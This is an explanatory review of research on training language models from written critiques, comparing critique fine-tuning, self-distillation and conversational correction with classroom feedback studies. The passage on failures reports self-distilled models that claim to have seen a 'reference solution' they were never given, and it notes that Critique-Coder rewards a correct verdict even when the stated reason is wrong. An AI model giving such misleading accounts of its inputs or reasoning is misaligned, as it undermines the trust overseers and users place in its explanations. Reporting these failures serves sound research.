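Telling students only whether their answers were right taught them almost nothing. Elaborated feedback did best, particularly on tests that required students to apply what they had learned, which matches the result of Butler, Godbole and Marsh's experiment with factual passages. But elaborated feedback includes hints and worked examples as well as explanations, so the pooled effect of 0.49 is not an estimate for any one of them.

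Verdicts have a near-zero effect, while teaching prompts succeed even though they also withhold the answer. This may be because a prompted student has to try again at once, usually with a clue and often with a form they half know. If they fail, a classmate or the teacher may supply the answer. A student who sees "incorrect" on a screen may go on to the next question without trying again.

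## Fine-tuning experiments that compare corrected answers with critiques

A researcher can train one copy of a language model on corrected answers and an identical copy on critiques, then give both the same test. This avoids a problem that weakens many of the classroom comparisons, where classes differ in ways that no researcher can fully remove. Several groups have run such experiments, mostly with mathematics problems and more recently with customer-service and shopping agents.

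### Three ways to train on a critique

If the airline agent wrongly changes a basic economy booking, we can write *x* for the conversation so far, *y* for the wrong action, *c* for the critique and *r* for the right action. Supervised fine-tuning raises log *P*(target | input), the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the target text given the input. A text is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), so this logarithm is a sum with one term per token.

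The critique can enter the formula in three ways:

- Revised answer as target: log *P*(*r* | *x*). Someone uses the critique to write *r*, and the trainer then throws the critique away.
- Critique in the input: log *P*(*r* | *x*, *y*, *c*). The model reads its mistake and the critique, and learns to produce the right action.
- Critique as target: log *P*(*c* | *x*, *y*). The model reads the mistake and learns to write the critique.

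Whichever method the trainer uses, the model gets only *x* at test time, so any benefit has to come from the changed weights.

Training on the revised answer alone resembles a recast, except that the model doesn't see the mistake for comparison. A model trained with the critique in its input is like a student who hears "You need past tense" and then says "visited". Training a model to produce the critique seems a strange way to teach verbs, because it is like asking a student only to state the rule.

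Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues developed the first method, which resembles a recast, in 2022 and 2023, mainly for writing summaries. They called it imitation learning from language feedback. A person comments on a model's summary, a model uses the comment to write several revisions, and the researchers pick the revision that follows the comment best and fine-tune on it. According to Tayal and colleagues, later researchers kept the critique in the input so that the model could learn how a critique leads to a correction. This risks also teaching the model to follow critiques that are wrong.

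### Critiques of mathematics answers

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained three small models to write critiques of answers. They took 50,000 questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational and quiz websites, about two thirds of which is mathematics. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, wrote a critique of each answer for the models to learn from. They compared these models with copies trained on three sets of answers: the original ones, original ones that GPT-4o had judged correct, and new ones written by GPT-4o.

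The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Training | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Answers GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| Answers GPT-4o wrote | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| Critiques GPT-4o wrote | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Training on critiques beat training on the best set of answers by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points, which the paper summarises as 4 to 10. The fairest comparison is with the answers GPT-4o wrote, because it also wrote the critiques. Over those answers, the advantages are 3.5, 11.8 and 6.7 points.

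Much of the 11.8-point gap reflects answer training that went badly. Training on GPT-4o's answers left Qwen2.5-7B slightly worse than no training at all and lowered its score on grade-school problems from 85.4 to 77.4. The result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is more convincing, since GPT-4o's answers helped that model a great deal and its critiques helped more. The advantage also doesn't depend on the two smallest tests, where one question can move a score by about three points, since it averages 7.1 points on the four larger tests.

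It is less clear that the models were learning from correction. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers it reviewed to be correct, so more than half of the critiques were approvals, and the mistakes in the rest were not the trained models' own. When Wang, Yue and Chen had GPT-4o critique answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had written itself, the average score was 55.1, two points lower than with the website answers. These models gained at least as much from critiques of other people's answers as from critiques of their own, which are closer to what a language teacher gives a student.

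The critiques didn't need to be very accurate. Wang, Yue and Chen inspected 50 of them and found that roughly 20% contained errors, such as a missed mistake or a complaint about a correct step. Mixing in 50,000 good worked answers from another dataset lowered the average from 57.1 to 54.8, and training on the critiques first and then on those answers lowered it to 51.6.

### When training on critiques backfires

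Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, repeated the comparison with 100,000 WebInstruct questions and got a different result. The student model answered each question, and a larger teacher model critiqued the answer and wrote a revised one. One copy of the student learned to write the critiques. A second, trained with the method they recommend, learned to write the revised answer from its own first answer and the critique. A third simply learned the teacher's answers to the same questions.

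The averages below cover five mathematics tests.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | S1.1-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Teacher's answers | 43.7 | 41.7 |
| Critique as target | 41.5 | 38.9 |
| Critique in the input | 46.9 | 46.1 |

(For the untrained S1.1-3B, the paper prints an average of 35.4, but the five scores it lists average 39.7.)

Here, training on critiques produced lower scores than training on plain answers from the same teacher, by 2.2 points on one model and 2.8 on the other. It also left S1.1-3B slightly worse than before training. This is only a partial failure to replicate *Critique Fine-Tuning*, because the result reversed when Kapusuzoglu and colleagues took their questions from a mathematics dataset. Llama then averaged 45.5 after training on critiques and 43.4 after training on the teacher's answers.

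Critique training also damaged other abilities. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a limit on length, Llama fell from 76.9% to 55.6% after training on GPT-4o's critiques. When the critiques were part of the input instead, it scored 76.1%. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute the drop to "output-format drift". The new training consists entirely of assessing answers, so the model partly loses its earlier tendency to answer questions. Critique training was also more sensitive to the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model's weights. Raising the rate fivefold lowered the critique-trained model's score by 9.2 points on average, compared with 2.6 for the model that had critiques in its input.

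Wang, Yue and Chen found the opposite on the same test, a rise from 26.6% to 33.5%. The most likely reason is that their models had never been trained to follow instructions, so they had little of that ability to lose, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a lot. Most people who want to correct a model are working with one that already follows instructions, so the loss seems more relevant to them.

Part of the clear lead in the table for putting the critique in the input comes from AMC23, one of the five tests, which has only 40 questions. Llama got 15 of them right after this training and 11 after training on the teacher's answers. Without AMC23, the lead over training on the teacher's answers falls from 3.2 points to about 1.6 for Llama, and from 4.4 to about 2.3 for S1.1-3B.

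In another experiment, which better tests whether a critique's content matters, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained copies of a model on about 10,000 problems, keeping the first and revised answers the same and changing only the critique. Some copies got the real critique, some a stock sentence, and some a real critique of a different problem. On the largest test, they scored 55.5%, 54.0% and 53.3% respectively, averaged over three training runs. The order was the same on the two smaller tests, where the gaps were larger but one percentage point is less than half a question. So the model does use what the critique says, and a critique of a different problem is worse than a stock sentence. But on the largest test, the real critique beat the stock sentence by only 1.5 points.

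### The same mistakes under four conditions

The October 2026 experiment by Zeng and colleagues comes closest to the classroom comparison of recasts with explanations. The student model first attempted the airline, retail and web-shop tasks. An expert model then reviewed each step and, for each wrong one, wrote a one-sentence critique and the right action. Every condition used the same attempts and annotations, and only the training on the wrong steps differed.

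With *f* for a fixed message that flags the mistake, and the other letters as before, the four conditions were:

- Replacement: log *P*(*r* | *x*)
- Flagged correction: log *P*(*r* | *x*, *y*, *f*)
- Critique: log *P*(*c* | *x*, *y*, *f*)
- Critique and correction: log *P*(*c*, *r* | *x*, *y*, *f*)

Three of the student models are from Google's Gemma 4 family, and Nemotron 3 Nano is from Nvidia. The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks that each model completed. The last column is the critique score minus the flagged-correction score.

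| Tasks and model | Untrained | Replacement | Flagged correction | Critique | Both | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline and retail: Gemma E2B | 24.5 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 46.6 | 5.6 |
| Airline and retail: Gemma E4B | 42.4 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 52.1 | 3.9 |
| Airline and retail: Gemma 31B | 65.1 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 2.4 |
| Airline and retail: Nemotron | 47.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 60.3 | 1.7 |
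| Web shop: Gemma E2B | 43.1 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 4.4 |
| Web shop: Gemma E4B | 42.1 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 62.6 | 1.5 |
| Web shop: Gemma 31B | 53.1 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 2.5 |
| Web shop: Nemotron | 24.3 | 31.6 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 58.9 | 17.7 |

Fine-tuning on critiques beat fine-tuning on flagged corrections in all eight settings, by an average of 5.0 points. Much of that average comes from one setting, Nemotron in the web shop, where the model scored 37.1 after corrections and 54.8 after critiques. Without that setting, the average gap falls to 3.1 points, which seems a better guide to what a trainer should expect.

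Several of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Each airline and retail score comes from 960 attempts (60 tasks, 16 times each), so at a success rate near 50%, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.3 points if the attempts are independent. This excludes variation between training runs, which can't be estimated from the paper because it gives only one score for each combination. Critiques scored higher in all eight comparisons, which is better evidence than any single gap. If critiques and corrections were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. The true chance is higher because the comparisons share tasks and an expert.

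The comparison with replacement matters more in practice, since a trainer who has the right action can substitute it for the mistake. Critiques still scored higher every time, but by only 0.3 points for Gemma E4B in the web shop and 0.8 for Gemma 31B.

The table also bears on Saxton's direct contrast hypothesis, because flagged correction shows the wrong and right actions together and replacement doesn't. Nemotron scored 5.5 points higher with flagged correction than with replacement on both sets of tasks, but the Gemma models showed no average gain. These results give the hypothesis little support, and the benefit of critiques doesn't come just from keeping the mistake visible.

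Zeng and colleagues say that nobody yet has a theory of why a model acts better after learning only to describe its errors. To check whether the training prevented the errors themselves, they had the expert review every step of new attempts. Copies trained on critiques and corrections needed fewer interventions than untrained ones in all six comparisons. Nemotron's errors in the web shop fell from 6.0 per attempt to 2.7. But when the expert stepped in to correct errors, the trained models completed fewer web-shop tasks than the untrained ones, so their remaining mistakes were probably ones the expert tended to miss.

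### What the critic needs to know

Gemma 31B was the expert in all eight settings and also the learner in two of them. Training on its own critiques and corrections raised its score by 4.3 points on the airline and retail tasks and by 7.9 points in the web shop. The model could see the answer key when it wrote its critiques, which is unusual for self-criticism. In the web shop, the key identified the product the customer wanted.

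When Zeng and colleagues removed the answer key, the three smaller models' scores fell by an average of 7.5 points on the airline and retail tasks.

| Model | Expert with answer key | Expert without it | Replacement, expert with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E2B | 46.6 | 34.2 | 35.9 |
| Gemma E4B | 52.1 | 44.7 | 49.7 |
| Nemotron | 60.3 | 57.7 | 52.1 |

The first two columns are for critiques and corrections together. For the same models and tasks, the gap between critiques and flagged corrections averaged only 3.7 points. The critic's knowledge therefore mattered about twice as much as whether it gave an explanation. Two of the three models did better with correct actions alone from an informed expert than with critiques and corrections from an uninformed one. All three still beat their untrained versions.

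Detailed instructions to the expert about what counts as a mistake mattered less than the answer key. When the expert had the key, cutting these instructions to a minimum lowered Gemma E2B's score by 6.5 points and Gemma E4B's by 2.1, and barely changed Nemotron's. A company that wants good critiques of its agent should probably give the reviewer the correct outcome of each case before writing a long marking guide.

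The experiment also suggests how to avoid the damage that Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found. Alongside the mistakes, Zeng and colleagues trained the model to repeat the steps that the expert had approved, at a tenth of the weight. Dropping those steps lowered Nemotron's score by 7.1 points, and they think this was because the model got worse at the ordinary, correct steps that make up most of an attempt. Giving the approved steps too much weight also lowered scores. At half weight, Nemotron lost 5.6 points and Gemma E2B lost 7.2.

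In mathematics, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues similarly got their worst results from corrections alone. With 25,000 examples and the critique in the input, the average score was 36.8 when every first answer was wrong, 38.6 when every one was right, and 39.9 with an even mixture. A model seems to need confirmation of what it does well as well as correction of what it does badly. The extra worked answers that lowered scores in *Critique Fine-Tuning* came from another dataset, so they could not have provided that confirmation.

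Zeng and colleagues also tested full demonstrations as an alternative to correction, training the smaller models to copy the expert's own attempts from start to finish. On the airline and retail tasks, this worked about as well as critiques and corrections for two models and worse for Nemotron. In the web shop, success fell to between 15% and 19%, below the untrained models, because the trained models had learned to search for products as the expert did but not when to stop, so they ran out of turns without buying anything. Mixing demonstrations half and half with critiques and corrections gave the two small Gemma models their best airline and retail scores, but Nemotron did worse with the mix than with critiques and corrections alone.

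A second round of attempts, annotation and training raised web-shop scores by another 5.3 points on average. On the airline and retail tasks, it helped the two small Gemma models slightly, but Gemma 31B's score fell from 69.4 to 65.4.

### Stronger teachers

A critique can look better than a corrected answer just because a better model wrote it. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* found this problem in a related two-stage method, which fine-tunes a learner on one model's example answers and then trains it with another model's judgments as rewards. Nearly all of the second stage's large apparent improvement came from using a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, for the examples and a stronger one, such as GPT-4, for the judgments. When GPT-4 wrote the examples too, fine-tuning on them alone did better than the two-stage method.

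This objection applies to *Critique Fine-Tuning*'s comparison with website answers, where GPT-4o only did the filtering, but not to its comparison with answers that GPT-4o wrote. Wang, Yue and Chen also had the weaker GPT-4o-mini write the critiques for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the model averaged 52.0, 5.1 points below the result with GPT-4o's critiques but still 1.6 points above the result with GPT-4o's answers. The critic's quality therefore matters. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) likewise reports that a weaker model's critiques can improve a stronger model, and that poor critiques help less than good ones.

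In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, one expert model, Gemma 31B, wrote both the critiques and the corrections. It completed only 53.1% of the web-shop tasks on its own, and all three smaller models beat that score after training on its critiques and corrections. They could do so because Gemma used the answer key when writing its comments but didn't have it when doing the tasks itself.

The strictest control is to train models only on their own writing, without a teacher. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had models write solutions to mathematics problems and critiques of those solutions. They kept only the solutions and critiques that reached the right conclusion, then trained one copy of each model on its own solutions and another on the same number of its own critiques. Across four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters,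 the copies trained on critiques scored higher by 0.8, 1.2, 2.6 and 1.2 points on average. For the two smallest models, critique training improved on the original model by half a point or less.

When the same model writes both the answers and the critiques, training on critiques usually works better than training on answers, typically by one to four points. The larger gains in *Critique Fine-Tuning* look like the exception, and Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found cases where critiques did worse.

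### Longer targets

Critiques of mathematics answers tend to be longer than the answers, which gives the model more text to learn from. Wang, Yue and Chen tested the effect of length by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques about as long as ordinary answers. It averaged 55.2, compared with 57.1 when trained on the full set of critiques and 50.4 when trained on GPT-4o's answers. This suggests that length explains at most 1.9 of the 6.7-point gain, although questions with short critiques may differ from the others.

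Zeng and colleagues report no such control, and length could matter more in their design. Their training formula sums over tokens, so a longer target on a wrong step counts for more relative to the approved steps. If a critique has 30 tokens and a right action has 15, training on the action alone has about the same balance as training on the critique with the approved steps at twice the weight. A weight of a tenth on the approved steps suited critiques and corrections together, and scores fell when it was too high, so corrections alone might have done better with a lower weight. This could plausibly account for a point or two of the average gap, but probably not for Nemotron's 17.7-point gap in the web shop.

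### Critiques that contain the answer

A critique often reveals the right answer, and the model may be learning from that answer. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), programming agents solved 40.6% of their tasks with detailed critiques from a strong model in their context, and 26.8% with general guidance. Part of the difference came from what the paper calls "backseat driving", in which the critic supplies code and the agent copies it.

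Agents in the fine-tuning experiments can't copy in this way because they get no critique at test time. But an answer revealed in the training critiques would still change what the results mean. *Critique Fine-Tuning* describes critiques that suggest improvements as well as finding flaws, and a critique that works out the right solution is a corrected answer with comments. Its advantage over a plain answer might then come from containing both the answer and the comments.

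The same doubt applies to the critique condition in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues. They write in the main text that this condition never trains on the right action, but in the appendix they write that they used the expert's whole comment as the critique. For the airline and retail tasks, that comment was one sentence about the mistake, followed by "Instead:" and the right action. If they left the right action in, the condition was closer to an explanation with explicit correction, and the experiment doesn't show that an explanation alone works better than the right answer. There is some evidence that they took it out. Adding the right action as a separate target raised scores by 2.1 points on average, which would be a little surprising if the critique already contained it.

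A critique can imply an answer without stating it. An agent told that "Basic economy flights cannot be changed" can infer that it should refuse, and a learner told "You need past tense" can produce "visited" if they know the verb. Researchers could separate the effects of the critique and the answer by having a model rewrite each critique to name only the broken rule, then comparing that version with the same critique plus the answer. This should be fairly easy in mathematics, where a critique can identify a false step without giving the correct one.

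## Reinforcement learning and self-distillation with written feedback

The reward in reinforcement learning is a single number, so converting a critique into a reward discards most of its content. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* gives the example of a correct but redundant answer and a compact one full of typos. Both might earn a reward of 0.8, even though they need different corrections.

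A reward also doesn't show which part of a long answer was wrong. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual baseline in this research, a model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. Suppose the airline agent succeeds in two of eight attempts. The average is 0.25, so every token in a failed attempt gets a score of −0.25, whether it belongs to the greeting, the correct database search or the forbidden booking change. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, even if a supervisor could explain what went wrong.

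### Scoring the same answer twice

Self-distillation turns a written comment into a separate score for each token. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use these steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A program, a person or another model comments on the answer.
3. The same model reads the question and the comment, then calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its original answer. It does not write a new one.
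4. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model's probabilities without the comment move toward its probabilities with the comment.

Researchers call the model a "student" when it sees only the question and a "teacher" when it also sees the comment, so the teacher has more information than the student but is no more capable.

With *x* for the question, *y* for the answer and *c* for the comment, the loss is a sum over the positions *t* in the answer:

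Loss = Σ KL( *P*(next token | *x*, *y* before *t*) ‖ *P*(next token | *x*, *c*, *y* before *t*) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The algorithm treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore comments.

In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, a user asks for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to *n*. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes *n*, and the user replies, "Don't include n." The table shows invented probabilities for the token after `range(1, n`.

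| Next token | Without the comment | With the comment | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.90 | 0.15 | −1.79 |
| `)` | 0.08 | 0.80 | +2.30 |
| Anything else | 0.02 | 0.05 | +0.92 |

The last column is the training signal. The algorithm makes `+` less likely here and `)` more likely. The loss at this position is 0.90 × 1.79 − 0.08 × 2.30 − 0.02 × 0.92, or about 1.41. At the word `return`, the comment would barely change the model's probabilities, so the loss would be close to zero. The model inferred the location of the mistake from the comment, even though the user never pointed to the `+`.

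Self-distillation is more like human learning than supervised fine-tuning is, because the model learns nothing from a comment it can't interpret, since such a comment doesn't change its probabilities.

### Feedback from programs

Hübotter and colleagues tested the method on 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025. The feedback was the output from running the code (such as an error message or a failed test) or one of the model's own correct solutions, if it had found one. The model got no feedback in the final test.

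| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9% |
| GRPO | 41.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's own successful answers | 42.7% |
| Self-distillation | 48.8% |

Self-distillation also reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. It lowered the average score on four tests of unrelated skills only slightly, from 43.5 to 42.4, while GRPO lowered it to 41.8.

However, the model was trained and tested on the same 131 problems, as Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* Only half of the checks on each solution were hidden during training. The coding result therefore shows that the model kept what it had learned about these problems after the feedback was gone, but it provides little evidence about whether that learning transfers to other problems.

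The science and tool-use experiments tested models on new questions of the same types as the training questions. The only "feedback" was the model's own correct answer from another attempt. Self-distillation averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, but most of that lead came from one model's chemistry score, which was 80.0% with self-distillation and about 57% with GRPO. Across the other nine combinations of model and subject, self-distillation led by only about one point on average, and GRPO scored higher in three.

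Hübotter and colleagues also varied what the teacher saw on the programming problems.

| What the teacher saw | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Program output | 39.9% |
| One of the model's correct solutions | 42.6% |
| Program output and correct solutions | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 44.5% |

Program output alone did no better than GRPO. In the standard template, program output appears only when the model has no correct solution to show, so the gain in the third row probably comes from having some feedback on every failure, not from seeing both kinds of feedback together. The row is therefore weak evidence that learners need both negative and positive evidence.

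Self-distillation's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model from an older family, did worse with self-distillation than with GRPO. Similarly, a teacher's prompts are little use to a learner who doesn't know enough to act on them.

In a final experiment, the model repeatedly attempted one hard problem at a time and distilled the feedback into its weights after each batch of attempts. On nine very hard problems, it found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs. When the feedback stayed in the conversation instead, the success rate was 35.6%, lower than the 41.5% for repeated attempts without feedback. The conversation eventually filled the model's context, so the earliest feedback dropped out.

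### Directing the signal to the mistake

A teacher who says "Oh, you *visited* your sister" stresses one word to draw attention to it. Self-distillation can similarly single out particular words, but how well it does so depends on the wording of the feedback.

In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 282 mathematics problems. One copy learned from rewards alone. Two others learned by self-distillation, one from a reference solution and the other from a critique by a larger model that could see the reference solution. In the critique, the larger model copied the student's correct steps, rewrote the first wrong one in the student's style, and continued to the answer.

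On 30 new problems, without feedback, the copies succeeded in 19.7%, 30.6% and 35.8% of attempts respectively. Critiques beat reference solutions by 19 of 360 attempts, but Kara and Ersoy picked each method's best checkpoint using the same 30 problems, so the size of that lead is very uncertain.

The analysis of individual tokens is more informative. When the teacher was given a reference solution, it lowered the probability of almost every token in the student's answer, even when the answer was right, because the reference used different wording and notation. When it was given the critique, it lowered probabilities mainly around the mistake. The name "critique" is slightly misleading, because this feedback supplies the answer. It is closer to an explicit correction that keeps as much as possible of what the learner said, whereas the reference solution gives the learner someone else's answer.

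Small changes to the critique had large effects. If the critique described a step as correct without copying it, the teacher still made that step less likely. If it quoted a wrong step before correcting it, the teacher made the wrong tokens more likely, probably because language models tend to continue a familiar passage the way it continued before. Hübotter and colleagues saw a similar effect when they showed the teacher the original attempt. Saxton's hypothesis predicts that seeing the wrong and right forms together helps people, but in self-distillation, repeating the wrong form can reinforce it.

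### Short reasons from human annotators

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge model on feedback written by people. The judge reads two answers to a request, lists the criteria that matter, and decides which answer is better. The training data came from annotators who had also compared the two answers and explained their choice in one or two sentences. The student received only the request and the two answers, while the teacher also received the annotator's reason.

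Hong and colleagues measured how the annotator's reason changed the teacher's entropy at each position, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when the model strongly favors one. A reason could make the teacher more or less certain. When an annotator wrote that an answer "correctly includes" something, the teacher gave "Correctness" a 97% probability as the next criterion. In a judgment about a story, the student gave "Originality" 83%, but the annotator had stressed verifiable facts, and the teacher spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

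They then trained on only the 30% of positions where uncertainty fell least or rose most. The table shows accuracy for the larger of their two models (30 billion parameters) on two benchmarks not in the training data. The judges saw no human reasons during these tests.

| Training | Chat | Factuality | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the right verdict | 74.1 | 71.8 | 87.4 | 80.3 |
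| Self-distillation, all positions | 76.7 | 78.5 | 81.4 | 80.2 |
| Self-distillation, selected positions | 80.5 | 79.2 | 84.2 | 82.5 |

(The mathematics column is from RewardBench 2. On the other benchmark's mathematics questions, the three methods were within about a point of each other.)

Written reasons helped most when the hard part was choosing what to value. A plain reward worked at least as well when an answer was either right or wrong. Without position selection, the reasons gave this model no overall gain.

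The selection rule complicates the comparison with drawing a learner's attention to an error. Self-distillation already concentrates on the relevant words. In a sample of judgments, the names of criteria made up 0.4% of the tokens but 11.1% of the loss. Concentration alone doesn't seem to be enough, because training on the positions where uncertainty changed most, in either direction, scored 79.7 overall, about the same as training on random positions (79.6). The helpful positions seem to be those where the reason reduced the model's excessive confidence in a choice, or at least didn't push it toward one particular word.

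The nearest classroom parallel may be asking "Are you sure?", which helped learners generalise in Carroll's experiment on English nouns. But the evidence for preferring one direction comes mostly from the larger model. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 79.0 with the selected positions and 78.4 with the 30% at the opposite end.

Hong and colleagues had a strong model write detailed marking criteria for every example, on average 7.7 times as long as the human reasons. With selected positions, the smaller judge did better with the shorter human reasons, scoring 79.0 after training on them and 77.7 after training on the criteria. Hong and colleagues suggest that the annotators named what had decided their choice, while the longer criteria added less important points.

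### When self-distillation makes a model worse

Kim and colleagues applied Hübotter and colleagues' method to 14,000 varied mathematics problems, giving the teacher a full correct solution. One model's score on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 difficult questions, fell by about 40%. GRPO raised the same model's score slightly.

This seems to happen because a teacher that can see the solution has no need to hesitate. On 100 problems, the model's unaided answers contained an average of 13,054 tokens and about 183 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". When the model could see the solution, the averages fell to 1,873 tokens and 9 such words. Self-distillation then trains the student to sound just as confident about problems it hasn't solved, so it no longer checks its work or tries other approaches.

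Two further experiments support this explanation. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers that it had written while shown the solutions, and its AIME score fell from 54.8 to 20.2. When they instead used 800 correct answers written without the solutions, the score fell only to 51.0. They also penalised expressions of doubt during ordinary GRPO training, which lowered performance by a smaller amount.

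The successes came from narrower tasks. Hübotter and colleagues used chemistry questions of only six main types, and a model can answer familiar types without much exploration. When Kim and colleagues trained on 128 or fewer mathematics problems, self-distillation quickly raised scores on those problems, but performance on new ones fell.

Robert and Qader (2026) review this research in *One Symptom, Three Levers* and conclude that extra information helps only if the student could work it out for itself at test time. In the studies they compare, final answers and full solutions tend to be useless or harmful, while hints, critiques aligned with the student's errors, and program output tend to help. They acknowledge that no experiment has compared all of these under the same conditions, so the ranking is provisional.

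The distinction makes sense, though, because a solution to one problem doesn't help with the next. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that when the teacher sees a solution to each problem, the student can learn only an average of what many differently informed teachers would do. But a rule such as "Basic economy flights cannot be changed" applies to every later customer, and the agent can find it in its written policy.

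Robert and Qader also describe a model that became more reliable at its usual approach after self-distillation but lost some of its alternatives, which average accuracy can hide. The model solved 73.4% of problems on a single attempt, up from 71.9%, but the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

Other failures are easier to see. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) describes trained models that mention a "reference solution" they have not been shown. This became more common throughout training, while accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), a small model working on multi-turn tasks succeeded on 13.3% of validation tasks after 5 training steps, 9.8% after 10 and none after 15. An airline agent corrected in this way could fail similarly. It seems essential to keep training runs short and to test the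 model often on new tasks without the feedback.

### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods by how much of a critique each one preserves. Preference methods are near the low end because they reduce the critique to a number. Methods that condition the model on the full text, such as the feedback-conditional policy in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, are at the high end.

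Here the model learns to produce an answer *y* given the question *x* and the comment *c* that the answer received, so training raises log *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*). Even bad answers are useful, because the model learns them as examples of what earns an unfavorable comment. To get a good answer, the user puts a favorable comment in the input, such as a statement that the code is correct and compact. Critique fine-tuning does the reverse, training the model to predict the comment from the answer.

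In theory, when a trained model is asked for an answer that would earn a particular comment, its probability of giving each answer is proportional to the original model's probability times the chance that the answer would earn that comment. Suppose the original model writes a short program 20% of the time and a long one 80% of the time, and a reviewer would call 60% of the short ones and 5% of the long ones "correct and compact". If asked for a program that would earn that comment, the trained model should write a short one 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 75% of the time.

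In a second stage, the model answers with praise in its input, receives new comments from users or a reviewing model, and trains on those comments. In pilot experiments, this method matched or beat standard training with rewards. The model didn't need a new critique of each test answer to keep these gains, but it still needed a line of praise in its input, so it had not quite learned to behave well without feedback.

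### Practising criticism and practising conversation

Reinforcement learning can also reward the model for giving feedback. In *Critique-Coder* (2025), Ruan and colleagues replaced a fifth of the ordinary programming tasks with tasks in which the model critiques a proposed solution. The model earns a reward if its final verdict on whether the solution is correct is right. The resulting models wrote better programs than models trained only on ordinary tasks, even without critiques during the test. The method needs no human comments because the model writes all the feedback. But a critique with the right verdict and the wrong reason earns full reward, so the result doesn't show that the reasons were good.

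Cook and colleagues instead aimed to make a student model better at using feedback, so they kept feedback in the conversation during their main tests. They trained the student in dialogue with a teacher model, a method they call social meta-learning. The teacher was either a fixed copy of the student or a stronger model, and it sometimes saw the results of running the student's code instead of the correct answer.

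Reinforcement learning in these dialogues worked much better than fine-tuning on successful dialogues, and better than practising the problems in a single turn. The skill transferred from programming to mathematics and vice versa, and it persisted in conversations longer than those in training. The trained models also did better, and made fewer premature attempts at an answer, when a user revealed the details of a task gradually, although every training problem had been complete from the start.

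Social meta-learning did relatively little to make models ask questions, so Cook and colleagues added a stage of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They took dialogues in which the student had answered wrongly and replaced some of the wrong answers with questions, most often near the start. To make the questions useful, they let the student see the teacher's private information while it wrote them. Models that went through this stage first were more likely to ask for what they needed.

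## Tests of whether models act on a correction in conversation

Many corrections reach a model in conversation and never change its weights. They are useful only if they improve the next answer, so tests should measure whether the model corrects its mistake. Researchers can test this more cleanly with models than with pupils because they control the wording of the correction and know that the model has received all of it.

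### Ten chances to fix an answer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, gave models nearly ideal feedback to see how much of it they would use. A "solver" model answered a question. If it was wrong, it received a comment and tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier answers and the comments on them in its context. The comments came in three versions:

- a bare verdict that the answer was wrong
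- the solver's own reflection on its mistake, written with the right answer in view
- an explanation by another model, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the right answer and, for some tests, the full solution

In one example, a man with 58 golf balls loses 23 and then 2 more. The solver finds that 35 are left after the first loss, but then subtracts 2 from 58. According to the comment, it should subtract 2 from 35. A filter removed the final answer from all comments, so in classroom terms the comments were teaching prompts with detailed clues.

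The table shows how many percentage points GPT-4.1 mini's comments added to the final score, compared with bare verdicts. AIME 2024 is the 30-question mathematics competition, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions.

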